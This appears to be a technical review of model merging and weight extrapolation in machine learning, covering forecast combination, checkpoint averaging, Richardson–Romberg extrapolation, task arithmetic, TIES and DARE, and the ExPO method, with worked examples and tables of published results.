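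Moayedikia shows that, for quadratic losses, the loss a task suffers from merging depends on angles measured using the curvature of the loss rather than on ordinary angles. Task vectors can therefore interfere badly even when they are at right angles, and combine without harm even when they point the same way. The Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large curvatures and many close to zero, so a few directions may decide the outcome. These directions are difficult to measure, and measuring them may not help. In Moayedikia's experiment with transformers, which used three random seeds, a curvature-based score tracked the damage from merging no better than the plain distance between the weights.

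### Two forecasts that miss on the same side

Economists reached the same formula by another route. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out how to combine two unbiased forecasts of the same quantity so that the result has the smallest possible variance. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, set out the rule and study the cases in which one forecast gets a negative weight. Call the forecasts 0 and 1, let σ0 and σ1 be the typical sizes of their errors, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The best weight on forecast 1 is

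(σ0² − ρ·σ0·σ1) / (σ0² + σ1² − 2ρ·σ0·σ1)

This is the formula for α* with σ replacing the error length and ρ replacing the cosine. The weight on forecast 1 is greater than 1, and the weight on forecast 0 is negative, when ρ > σ1/σ0.

Subtracting the worse of two forecasts makes sense when both miss in the same direction, because the worse one then shows which way the better one is wrong. Suppose one forecaster predicts 6% unemployment and another predicts 5%, and the first always misses by twice as much as the second and in the same direction. Twice the second forecast minus the first gives 4%, which is exactly right.

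When two forecasts are similar, the best weight is very sensitive to the correlation between their errors. If forecast 0 has errors 10% larger than forecast 1, the weight on forecast 1 is 0.96 at a correlation of 0.90, 1.38 at 0.95 and 3.78 at 0.99. A small mistake in estimating the correlation can therefore turn a slight interpolation into an extreme extrapolation. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that the simple average has often beaten the estimated optimum. This is usually attributed to estimation error, but Elliott points out that this explanation can only be right if the gains from the optimum are small.

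Radchenko and colleagues found that setting negative weights to zero, the standard remedy, stabilises the estimates but is rarely the best choice in simulations. It was better to allow some extrapolation, with a lower limit on the weights chosen by tuning. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, this method beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation, by up to 20% for economic growth and by more than 20% for unemployment.

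### Checkpoints that bounce between the walls of a valley

Whether the best model lies between two checkpoints of a language model or beyond them can depend on whether the checkpoints are averaged first. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps late in pretraining. Along the line between consecutive checkpoints, the loss was U-shaped, and the midpoint was clearly better than either end. When they replaced each checkpoint with the average of the latest eight, the loss fell steadily along the line from one average to the next, which suggested that a better model lay beyond the later average.

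Zhou and colleagues explain this with a loss surface shaped like a river valley, with a gentle slope along the river and steep walls on both sides. Training moves slowly downstream while it bounces from wall to wall. Suppose two successive checkpoints have errors of (1, 1) and (0.9, −1), where the first number is the distance left to travel along the river and the second is the position across it. The formula gives α* = 0.52, because the bounces nearly cancel at the midpoint. If averaging reduces the bounces to 0.02 and −0.02 and leaves the gap along the river at 0.1, the formula gives α* = 8.7. What remains of the errors is almost entirely a shared lack of progress downstream. (Both figures treat the walls and the river as equally curved. Steeper walls would bring the second one down.)

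Extrapolating from the averages lowered the validation loss further, without any more training, in GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 2 billion weights. Part of this gain probably comes from undoing the lag that averaging causes. An average of eight checkpoints taken 500 steps apart is, on average, 1,750 steps behind the newest one. If the weights drift steadily, extrapolating by 3.5 times the gap between successive averages only catches up with the newest checkpoint, though without the bouncing around that individual checkpoints show.

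### Averaging many siblings

The argument behind Wang and colleagues' merging curves also applies to siblings in this picture. If N siblings have independent errors that average to zero, each with expected squared length s, the error of their average has expected squared length s/N. Averaging two siblings therefore halves the expected loss, as in the first worked pair, and averaging ten reduces it to a tenth.

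In practice, sibling models start from the same checkpoint and often learn from the same data, so they also share some error. If each model's error is a common part b plus an independent part with mean zero and expected squared length s, the average of N models has expected loss ½(|b|² + s/N). Averaging more models can't reduce this below ½|b|².

Averaging sibling models reduces the errors that differ between them, and extrapolation can reduce the error they share if it lies along the direction in which training was moving. Suppose ten undertrained children each have an error of 0.6 in the first direction and independent side effects of size 0.1 in other directions. Averaging them leaves the error of 0.6 unchanged but reduces the squared side effect from 0.01 to 0.001. Extrapolating from the parent past this average to α = 2.48 gives a loss of 0.003, compared with 0.029 for the best extrapolation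 from one child.

*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) proves that, in any quadratic bowl, the loss of a weighted average of models is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses. The reduction in loss is half the spread of the models' weights around their average, weighted by the bowl's curvature. For two models it equals ½·α(1 − α)·dᵀHd, which Singh and colleagues used to estimate the height of a loss barrier. The loss between two models rises by this amount if they sit at the bottoms of separate dips and falls by it if they sit on the sides of one bowl. The guarantee meets only the weakest standard, which is to do no worse than the mean of the sources. Beyond either model α(1 − α) is negative, so an extrapolated model in the bowl always has a higher loss than a straight line through the two models' losses would give. For the undertrained child at α = 1.5, the line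 gives 0.028 and the actual loss is 0.091.

The gain from averaging two equally good models depends on the angle φ between their errors. The midpoint's loss is (1 + cos φ)/2 times that of either model, which is half at 90 degrees and 95% at about 26 degrees. *Model soups* reports a similar pattern for pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models, although it measures the angle between the two task vectors because the ideal weights are unknown. The closer that angle was to 90 degrees, the more the midpoint's accuracy exceeded the pair's mean accuracy. Changing the learning rate, the random seed or how the training images were distorted produced wider angles.

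### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

The bowl describes errors in the weights, but what matters to a user is errors in the predictions. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derived a formula for the expected squared error of a network that averages the weights of M separately trained models:

expected error = bias² + (1/M)·variance + ((M − 1)/M)·covariance + O(Δ²)

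The bias is the gap between the right answer and the average prediction over many repeats of the whole training procedure. The variance measures how much a single run's prediction scatters around that average, and the covariance measures how far two runs' predictions scatter in the same direction. Δ is the largest distance between any model's weights and the averaged weights, and Ramé and colleagues call the term containing it the locality term. For simplicity, they assume that the runs are statistically alike and that the right answers contain no noise.

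Averaging M models divides the variance by M and leaves the bias unchanged, but covariance between the models limits the gain. If the covariance is 80% of the variance, averaging 20 models removes 19% of the variance, and no number of models can remove more than 20%. Lowering the covariance requires models that make different mistakes, but if they differ too much, their weights are also further apart, which increases Δ.

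Ramé and colleagues use the formula to explain why averaging helps much more on some kinds of unfamiliar data than on others. When the test images look different from the training images but the same rule connects images to labels, variance grows with the difference, according to a simplified theory of wide networks. Averaging helps in this case because it reduces variance. When the rule itself changes, the bias grows instead. Their example is a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed at test time. All the models learn the same wrong rule, so averaging doesn't correct it. The explanation also fits CLIP's results, where soups and WiSE-FT gained more on the shifted test sets than on ImageNet.

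The experiments used DomainBed, a benchmark that trains a ResNet-50 on images in several styles or from several places and tests it on a style or place it has not seen. All the models started from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy over five datasets for two ways of preparing the new output layer.

| Method | Output layer starts random | Output layer trained first |
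|---|---|---|
| Best single model of 20, chosen on held-out data | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Average of checkpoints along one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Output ensemble of 20 models | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Average of the weights of 20 models | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Average of the weights of 60 models | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Averaging 20 models beat the best single one by about 2 points and at least roughly matched the ensemble, with a twentieth of the compute needed to run it. Averaging models from separate runs was only slightly better than averaging checkpoints from one run, which takes far less compute to train. On one dataset, Ramé and colleagues compared 60 checkpoints from one run with 60 models from separate runs, and the average of the separate runs gradually pulled ahead as they added models. This advantage held only when the training settings differed mildly and the runs started from the same output layer.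 With extreme settings or separately initialised output layers, the average could be worse than its members.

### Why a weight average resembles an ensemble

Ramé and colleagues' formula relies on an expansion that Izmailov and colleagues had used for checkpoints of a single run. In this expansion, the predictions of a weight average and an ensemble differ only by an amount of order Δ². The larger differences, which are proportional to each model's distance from the average, cancel when the ensemble averages the models' predictions.

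*Model soups* goes further and estimates the difference between the losses of the two methods. For two models,

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ ½·α(1 − α)·(−L_soup″(α) + β²·V)

L_soup″ is the curvature of the averaged model's loss along the line, and β is a constant that rescales the logits so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. V is the variance, over the possible labels, of the difference between the two models' logits, with each label weighted by the probability that the averaged model assigns to it.

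A loss that curves upward favours the soup, while V always favours the ensemble. V is small when the two models are nearly identical or when the averaged model is confident in its answers. On pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models, the estimate correlated strongly with the true difference between soup and ensemble and usually had the right sign, as long as models trained at the highest learning rate, which had moved far from the starting checkpoint, were excluded.

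Ensembles of neural networks usually beat their best member, so a soup whose loss is close to the ensemble's should beat the best member too. A bowl-shaped loss alone is not enough to expect this, because the lowest loss between two models may be at one of the models themselves.

### How long to train models before averaging them

Long fine-tuning can produce a model that performs well alone but merges poorly with others. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, offer a theory of this. They fine-tune one pretrained model separately on several tasks, average the results and bound the average's error across all the tasks. The bound is made up of an optimisation error, which measures how far the merged model is from the best fit to the training data, and a generalisation error, which measures how much worse it does on new data. They bound the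 generalisation error in terms of how much the merged weights would change if a single training example were different.

Training for more steps reduces the optimisation error, which falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, but it also makes the model more sensitive to its particular training examples. This sensitivity grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the learning rate, and shrinks with more data. The best length of training is therefore somewhere in between. Earlier theories borrowed from federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model and average them regularly, covered only the optimisation error and so implied that longer training is always better.

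Li and colleagues tested this on 20 image classification tasks and thousands of fine-tuned models. For ResNets, they compared 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 fine-tuning steps, averaging the results over 15 random groups of tasks. Over this range, the merged model's loss rose steadily for some networks and fell steadily for others. They interpret this to mean that the best length of fine-tuning differs between networks. That is reasonable, but a theory that allows the loss to rise, fall or do both is hard to contradict by testing only four lengths. The theory also gives only an upper bound, which doesn't predict the actual loss.

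The framework extends the bowl picture by explaining how training settings affect the errors. Short training leaves much to learn, and long training adds errors specific to each model's data, much like the undertrained and overtrained children above. But the framework requires coefficients that are positive and add up to one, so it covers only averages, not extrapolation.

### Richardson–Romberg extrapolation

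Theory guarantees that extrapolating improves on both models for one kind of problem, which involves SGD with a constant step size (learning rate) γ. The weights keep bouncing around the minimum, typically at a distance proportional to √γ. Averaging the weights over the run removes the bounce, but the average still ends up slightly to one side of the minimum unless the loss is quadratic.

The reason is easiest to see with a single weight. Once the run has reached a steady state, the weight moves neither left nor right on average, so the slope of the loss must average zero over the positions the run visits. Near the minimum the slope at a distance e is about f″·e + ½·f‴·e², where f″ is the curvature and f‴ measures how the curvature changes from one side to the other. Setting the average to zero gives

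average of e ≈ −(f‴ / 2f″) × average of e²

If the loss is steeper on one side of the minimum, f‴ is not zero and the run spends more of its time on the gentler side. The average of e² is proportional to γ, so the bias is too. For many weights, Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, proved that the long-run average is

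θ̄(γ) = θ* + γ·Δ + (an error of order γ²)

where Δ is now a fixed direction that doesn't depend on γ. Doubling the step size doubles the main part of the bias. The method therefore takes three steps:

1. Run SGD at step size γ and average the weights.
2. Run it again at step size 2γ and average those weights.
3. Take twice the first average minus the second.

The main bias cancels because 2(θ* + γΔ) − (θ* + 2γΔ) = θ*, leaving only an error of order γ². Suppose there is one weight, with θ* = 0 and Δ = 1, and each average has a further error of exactly γ². The averages are then 0.11 at γ = 0.1 and 0.24 at γ = 0.2. Combining them gives 2(0.11) − 0.24 = −0.02, which is less than a fifth as far from the minimum as the better average.

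If model 0 is the average from the larger step size and model 1 is the average from the smaller one, the combination has path coefficient α = 2. The criterion also gives α* = 2, because the errors 2γΔ and γΔ point in exactly the same direction and the first is twice as long as the second, as in the unemployment forecast.

The guarantee can come with higher variance, depending on whether the two runs share their data. Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, show that the combination has the same limiting variance as a single run when both runs use the same examples in the same order, and five times that variance when the runs are independent. The combination doubles one run's random error and subtracts the other's. If the errors are independent, the variance is 2² + 1² = 5 times that of a single run. If the runs share their data, their errors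 are nearly the same, so subtracting one from twice the other leaves roughly the error of a single run.

*Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (2024) extends the result to runs of finite length. After a number of steps proportional to n, the typical error is the theoretical minimum, which shrinks as 1/√n, plus a remainder that shrinks faster, as n^(−3/4). This requires a step size proportional to 1/√n, so the length of the run must be known in advance.

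These theorems assume a small step size and a strongly convex loss, meaning a single bowl that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Dieuleveut and colleagues also require the loss's second to fifth derivatives to exist and stay bounded, and each noisy gradient to be correct on average and based on a fresh, independent example. Regularised logistic regression can meet such conditions, but deep networks don't, because their losses have many low points and two runs at different step sizes could settle in different ones. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the method works for deep networks.

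*On the Effectiveness of Richardson Extrapolation in Machine Learning* (Bach, 2020) examines when extrapolation works for other procedures. Extrapolation requires the weights to converge steadily along one direction. When they oscillate around the minimum, as they do under accelerated gradient descent (a faster variant that builds up momentum), extrapolation doesn't help, but it does little harm.

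In one of Bach's examples, doubling the average of all k steps of a run and subtracting the average of the first k/2 steps gives exactly the average of the last k/2 steps. The result is therefore both an extrapolation from the two averages, to α = 2, and an ordinary average of individual steps. For gradient descent without noise on a suitable convex problem, the error of the average of all k steps shrinks as 1/k, while the error of the average of the last k/2 steps shrinks exponentially because it leaves out the poor early steps.

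### Where the bowl picture fails

A quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate only near the minimum, and extrapolation goes beyond the region where the loss has been measured. In Moayedikia's general bound, the quadratic term grows with the square of the distance from the trained model, while the approximation's error grows with the cube. Going from α = 1.5 to α = 2 doubles the distance past model 1, which multiplies the quadratic term by four and the error by eight. An α* of 2.35 is therefore much less trustworthy than one of 0.85.

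The loss can also fail to be bowl-shaped between the two models. In a bowl, the loss along the line between them never rises above the weighted average of their losses, so any barrier rules out a single bowl. The collapse between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder is an extreme case, where calculating α* would make no sense.

The α that minimises the loss may not maximise accuracy, because a model can have a higher loss than another and still be more accurate. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives the right one a probability of 90%, 90% and 40% on three images. Its average loss is 0.38 and it gets two images right. A second model that gives the right label a probability of 55% on each image has an average loss of 0.60 but gets all three right.

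Accuracy also tends to change less smoothly. For the two versions of Qwen3-4B that Yang and colleagues interpolated, a parabola through the average error rates at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 is lowest at α = 1.11, just past the thinking model. But the measured accuracy was higher at α = 0.7 than at α = 1. A parabola through three points can't capture the abrupt switch to long reasoning that occurs between the two models.

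The ideal weights θ* depend on the data used to measure the loss. If a model has converged on its training loss, a short extrapolation won't lower that loss, but moving the weights may still lower the test loss. Moving further from the parent lowers it if training stopped short of what the task needs, and moving back toward the parent lowers it if the model has overfitted. The three worked cases concern errors on the data one cares about, and computing α* from the training loss could give the step the wrong sign.

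Each test has its own ideal weights, so α* for a pair of models depends on the test. Suppose the parent is at (1, 0) and the undertrained child is at (0.6, 0.1). For a test whose ideal weights are (0, 0), α* is 2.35, which is beyond the child. For a test whose ideal weights are (0.8, 0), the parent's error is (0.2, 0), the child's is (−0.2, 0.1), and α* is 0.47, which is between the two models. In practice, Kumar and colleagues' navigation model had a different best α for navigation, counting and mathematics with pictures.

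## Why are merges of models trained on different tasks scaled up?

Averaging models fine-tuned for different tasks dilutes what each one learned. The average of eight such models contains only an eighth of each one's fine-tuning change. The usual remedy is to multiply the averaged change by a factor greater than one, which extrapolates from the shared starting checkpoint past the average.

### Adding task vectors

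Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add up the specialists' task vectors, multiply the sum by one coefficient λ and add the result to the starting checkpoint:

θ_merged = θ_start + λ·(τ1 + τ2 + … + τN)

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tries 21 values of the scaling factor λ between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that works best on held-out data. Its main test uses CLIP models fine-tuned separately on eight kinds of image: car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, two sets of satellite photographs and two sets of digits. For each kind of image, it reports the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the matching specialist's, so 100% means the two are equally accurate.

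Sums of two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. With all eight task vectors available, the best merged model averaged 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a single model trained on all eight datasets together. The best merge often left some task vectors out.

### Why the average shrinks

Suppose eight task vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Their sum has length √8, or about 2.83, so their average has length about 0.35. The average includes each task vector at only one eighth of its original length.

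With λ = 0.3, the merged model keeps 0.3 of each task vector. In terms of the specialists' own weights, this is

θ_merged = −1.4·θ_start + 0.3·(θ1 + θ2 + … + θ8)

because the starting weights enter once on their own and are then subtracted 0.3 times for each of eight specialists, and 1 − 8 × 0.3 = −1.4. On the line from the starting checkpoint (α = 0) to the average of the specialists (α = 1), this model is at α = 2.4. In general, α = N·λ, and any λ above 1/N is an extrapolation past the average.

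The merged model is still only 0.85 from the starting checkpoint, closer than any specialist. Extrapolating to α = 2.4 is therefore less drastic than with a parent and a single child, where it would move the weights much farther than training did.

Treating task vectors as orthogonal is a reasonable approximation. Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of their CLIP models were nearly orthogonal, except for similar tasks, such as the two on digits or the two on satellite photographs.

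### The best coefficient in an idealised case

If each task's loss were an equally steep round bowl with its lowest point at that task's specialist, the plain average would have the lowest mean loss, even though averaging shrinks each task's vector. Scaling up helps only if each task is fairly insensitive to the other tasks' vectors. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls this property weight disentanglement and argues that task arithmetic requires it. The paper strengthens the property and improves the merges by fine-tuning a linearised version of CLIP, whose outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights.

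A small change to the bowl picture shows the effect. Let the loss for each task have curvature 1 along its own task vector and a smaller curvature ε in every direction at right angles to it. Let c be the cosine of the angle between any two task vectors, and write s = 1 + (N − 1)·c for the amount of each task vector that the sum contains. The mean loss over the N tasks is then lowest at

λ* = 1 / (s + ε·(N − s))

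When ε = 1, this is 1/N, which gives the plain average. When ε = 0 and the task vectors are at right angles, it is 1, so one should add each of them in full. The table uses ε = 1/3 and gives α* in brackets.

| Overlap between task vectors | 2 specialists | 4 specialists | 8 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 0.75 (1.5) | 0.50 (2.0) | 0.30 (2.4) |
| Some (c = 0.2) | 0.68 (1.4) | 0.42 (1.7) | 0.23 (1.9) |
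| Strong (c = 0.5) | 0.60 (1.2) | 0.33 (1.3) | 0.18 (1.4) |
| Identical (c = 1) | 0.50 (1.0) | 0.25 (1.0) | 0.13 (1.0) |

As the number of specialists grows, the best coefficient on each task vector falls, but the best merge scales up the average by more. Overlap between the specialists' changes reduces the scaling needed, because averaging doesn't dilute a change that they all share. Scaling up recovers only part of the loss from dilution. With eight specialists and no overlap, the best merge still has 70% of the starting checkpoint's excess loss, compared with 80% for the plain average.

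### Coefficients in practice

Ilharco and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, although the best value varied a lot between merges. With two specialists, λ = 0.5 gives the plain average. With eight, λ between 0.3 and 0.5 corresponds to α between 2.4 and 4.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) compared a fixed λ of 0.4 with a tuned value. The table shows average accuracy over eight image tasks for two sizes of CLIP and over seven language tasks for two sizes of T5. The last column shows results for the paper's own method.

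| Model | Specialists | Joint training | Plain average | Sum, λ = 0.4 | Sum, tuned λ | TIES, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 90.5 | 88.9 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| CLIP, large | 94.2 | 93.5 | 79.6 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| T5-base | 82.8 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large | 88.8 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 76.9 |

The fixed coefficient beat the plain average by 4 to 14 points in three cases, but it was too large for the small CLIP model, which scored 5 points below the plain average. Every merge was at least 8 points worse than the specialists, and most were much worse.

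Scaling can help even when all the models trained on the same task. Yadav, Tam and colleagues merged ten public BERT models for each of three language tasks. On RTE, the plain average scored 59.9%, the scaled sum 71.8% and an ensemble of the models' outputs 70.8%. Different developers had probably fine-tuned these models differently, so their task vectors may have overlapped little despite the shared task.

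Newer evidence gives no simple rule for which models need scaling. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, merged eight specialists built on Google's Gemma-2-9B and eight built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, giving each specialist its own coefficient. The best mixes that two search methods found for Llama had coefficients adding up to between 2.5 and 3.75, so the starting checkpoint had a weight between −1.5 and −2.75. When one of these searches had only 36 trials, forcing the coefficients to add up to 1 lowered Llama's scores on held-out benchmarks and raised Gemma's. But when Jeong and colleagues started with a mix whose coefficients added up to 1 and multiplied them all by a common factor, Gemma benefited and Llama did not. A factor of 1.5 raised Gemma's held-out average from 50.6 to 53.7, while the best factor for Llama was 1. The second test is cleaner because it changes only the scale,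 whereas the first also makes the search easier by narrowing it.

### TIES and DARE

A single coefficient scales up useful changes and interference alike. TIES, which stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", tries to remove the interference first:

1. In each task vector, keep the 20% of entries that are largest in size and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining positive changes and the remaining negative changes across the specialists, and choose the sign with the larger total.
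3. Average only the nonzero changes that have that sign.
4. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the starting weights.

Suppose five specialists change one weight by +0.9, +0.5, −0.3, +0.02 and −0.01. The plain average is +0.22. If trimming removes the last two changes, the positive changes outweigh the negative one by 1.4 to 0.3, so TIES averages 0.9 and 0.5 and changes the weight by +0.7. TIES therefore avoids much of the shrinkage before any scaling, because it divides by the number of specialists whose changes it keeps, not by all five.

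Specialists trimmed to the largest 20% of their changes were about as accurate as the full ones. Sign conflicts among the remaining entries occurred even between two specialists and became more common as more were added. Scaling still mattered after trimming and resolving these conflicts. When Yadav, Tam and colleagues removed parts of TIES one at a time, fixing the scaling factor λ at 1 hurt performance the most, lowering T5-base's validation score from 74.5% to 72.0%.

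DARE, a later method, sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a tenth of the changes remain, each ten times as large, and two specialists both change a given weight only 1% of the time. Averaged over the random choices, the merged weights are the same as without DARE, so DARE doesn't correct shrinkage and still needs a coefficient. DARE is often combined with TIES.

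Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the filtering in TIES and DARE. Their upper bound on a merged model's error includes a term for how much the tasks differ, and they prove that filtering reduces this term. Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a higher learning rate hurt models made by adding two task vectors more than it hurt the specialists.

### Larger models

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, ran 384 merges of specialists with up to 64 billion weights, built on Google's PaLM-2. The table shows merges of specialists that started from an instruction-tuned PaLM-2. A score of 1 means the merge matches each specialist on its own task.

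| Weights | 2 specialists, average | 2 specialists, scaled sum | 8 specialists, average | 8 specialists, scaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 8 billion | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 24 billion | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 64 billion | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Larger models lost less performance when merged, and at 64 billion weights the scaled sum of two specialists performed as well as the specialists themselves. Scaling mattered most for eight specialists of 24 billion weights, where the average kept 77% of the specialists' performance and the scaled sum kept 92%. For eight of the largest models, scaling made no difference. The choice between TIES, DARE and simpler methods also stopped mattering at that size. Yadav, Vu and colleagues suggest that interference is less of a problem in large models because they have so much spare capacity.

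The starting checkpoint had a larger effect. In one comparison, merging eight specialists instead of two lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39 when the specialists started from pretrained PaLM-2, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 when they started from the instruction-tuned version.

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared eight merging methods in *MergeBench*, using Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They trained their own specialists in following instructions, mathematics, coding, languages and safety, partly because public models from the same family don't always merge well. For example, CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat both derive from Llama-2 but merge badly. The best method, Localize-and-Stitch, adds only a small selected part of each task vector to the starting checkpoint. DARE tended to rank low, especially on the larger models, possibly because of its randomness. Joint training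 still did better than merging on the specialists' own tasks when those tasks were balanced and didn't conflict.

### What merging gains

A merged model is usually worse than each specialist on that specialist's own task, but it can handle more tasks. The clearest benefit is on tasks that none of the specialists were trained on. T5-large scored 27.6% on six such tasks before fine-tuning, and a TIES merge of its seven specialists scored 40.4%. In the PaLM-2 study, merges of more than six of the larger instruction-tuned specialists did better on unseen tasks than a model trained jointly on all the specialists' data.

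Jeong and colleagues' merges show how much the value of a merge depends on what it is compared with. Their specialists included the official instruction-tuned models from Google and Meta, which are good at most tasks. The table shows scores on benchmarks that were not used to choose λ. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses.

| | Gemma: best of 8 | Gemma: average | Gemma: scaled sum | Llama: best of 8 | Llama: average | Llama: scaled sum |
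|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 45.9 | 8.1 | 12.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Mathematics | 40.6 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 38.4 | 30.8 | 39.0 |
| Coding | 67.1 | 55.5 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Translation | 50.7 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Safety | 65.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 78.9 | 25.5 | 34.0 |
| Mean of the five | 49.7 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 46.5 | 33.2 | 37.6 |

The last row compares the merges with the best single model overall, which in both families is the official instruction-tuned one. The merges scored higher on this measure than the other seven specialists, but 9 to 13 points lower than the instruction-tuned model. Merging narrow specialists therefore gave a broader model, but anyone who already had a good general model would have done better to keep using it.

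Merging beat every specialist in some subjects. On Gemma, the scaled sum scored 5.4 points above the best specialist in mathematics, and the plain average scored 2.7 points above the best specialist in translation. Several Gemma specialists, including some trained on other subjects, had improved in both subjects, so averaging diluted the improvement less. But only two of the eight had learned to refuse harmful requests reliably, and merging lost much of that ability.

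Giving each specialist its own coefficient raised scores further, but mainly on the benchmarks used to choose the coefficients. After 200 trials on Llama, one search found a merge that averaged 64.6 on those benchmarks, compared with 54.8 for the official instruction-tuned model. On the held-out benchmarks, the merge averaged 45.5 and the official model 46.5.

Other exceptions are small or depend on information that a developer wouldn't normally have. Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 public T5 models for task vectors that would improve a specialist on its own task, and raised the average over four language tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. Some merges of two public T5 models also beat the specialists they combined, although the average merge kept 96.7% of the specialists' performance. Yadav, Tam and colleagues merged specialists for eleven language tasks and took the sign of each change from a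 jointly trained model. The merge scored 72.0%, compared with 71.4% for the specialists and 66.4% for ordinary TIES, which chooses signs by vote. Wrong signs therefore caused much of ordinary TIES's loss in that test, but finding the right ones required the joint training that merging is meant to avoid.

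## Does pushing a preference-trained model past its starting point improve it?

ExPO extrapolates the weights along the line from an SFT checkpoint (θ0) through the model preference-trained from it (θ1), to a point past θ1. It raised the scores of all twelve released models that Zheng and colleagues tried, but most of the gains were small, other language models gave the scores, and answers tended to get longer. For most other kinds of model pair, extrapolation has failed or given mixed results.

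Zheng and colleagues released ExPO in April 2024. In the final version of the paper, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), they changed the title and corrected some scores.

### The argument for extrapolating

The argument starts from how little preference training changes the weights. In Zephyr-7B, a model from the company Hugging Face, Zheng and colleagues found that SFT had moved the weights about 28 times as far as DPO did afterwards. Over such a short distance, they argue, a model's quality should change roughly in a straight line. If ω(θ) is the quality of the model with weights θ, then

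ω(θ(α)) ≈ ω(θ0) + α·[ω(θ1) − ω(θ0)]

Quality rose steadily with α between the two models. Extrapolating past α = 1 assumes that quality keeps rising, which in the bowl picture means that α* is greater than 1.

A straight line has no highest point, so the argument doesn't determine how far to extrapolate. Zheng and colleagues instead generate answers to the 1,000 held-out prompts at several values of α, score them with a reward model and keep the α with the highest average score.

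### Twelve released models

The twelve models have between 1.8 billion and 70 billion weights. Five were trained with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, two with several rounds of DPO, and five with RLHF. Zheng and colleagues tried α = 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 for each model.

They tested the resulting models on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a GPT-4 model. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the tested model's answer. Because GPT-4 Turbo tends to prefer longer answers, the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates statistically what the win rate would be if both sets of answers were equally long. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's answers in longer conversations on a scale of 1 to 10.

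| Model | Training | Chosen α | Gain in raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate, before | After | MT-Bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B alpha | DPO | 1.3 | +3.8 | 10.0% | 13.6% | +0.02 |
| Zephyr-7B beta | DPO | 1.1 | +0.9 | 13.2% | 14.0% | +0.04 |
| Tülu-2 7B | DPO | 1.5 | +3.0 | 10.2% | 11.7% | +0.03 |
| Tülu-2 13B | DPO | 1.5 | +4.3 | 15.5% | 17.6% | +0.26 |
| Tülu-2 70B | DPO | 1.5 | +7.6 | 21.2% | 25.7% | +0.24 |
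| Snorkel 7B | Repeated DPO | 1.3 | +4.1 | 24.0% | 26.4% | +0.07 |
| Llama-3 8B | Repeated DPO | 1.3 | +3.5 | 36.0% | 37.8% | +0.37 |
| Starling-7B alpha | RLHF | 1.2 | +3.2 | 18.3% | 19.5% | +0.09 |
| Starling-7B beta | RLHF | 1.5 | +3.0 | 25.8% | 26.4% | +0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | RLHF | 1.5 | +1.5 | 4.0% | 4.3% | +0.08 |
| InternLM2 7B | RLHF | 1.5 | +7.6 | 18.3% | 22.7% | +0.08 |
| InternLM2 20B | RLHF | 1.5 | +10.1 | 24.9% | 27.2% | +0.13 |

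Every model improved on every measure. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of up to about 1.4 points, so several of the individual gains could be noise, but all twelve are very unlikely to be. Zheng and colleagues chose α using different prompts from those in the two benchmarks, so the gains don't come from picking the α that happened to score best on them.

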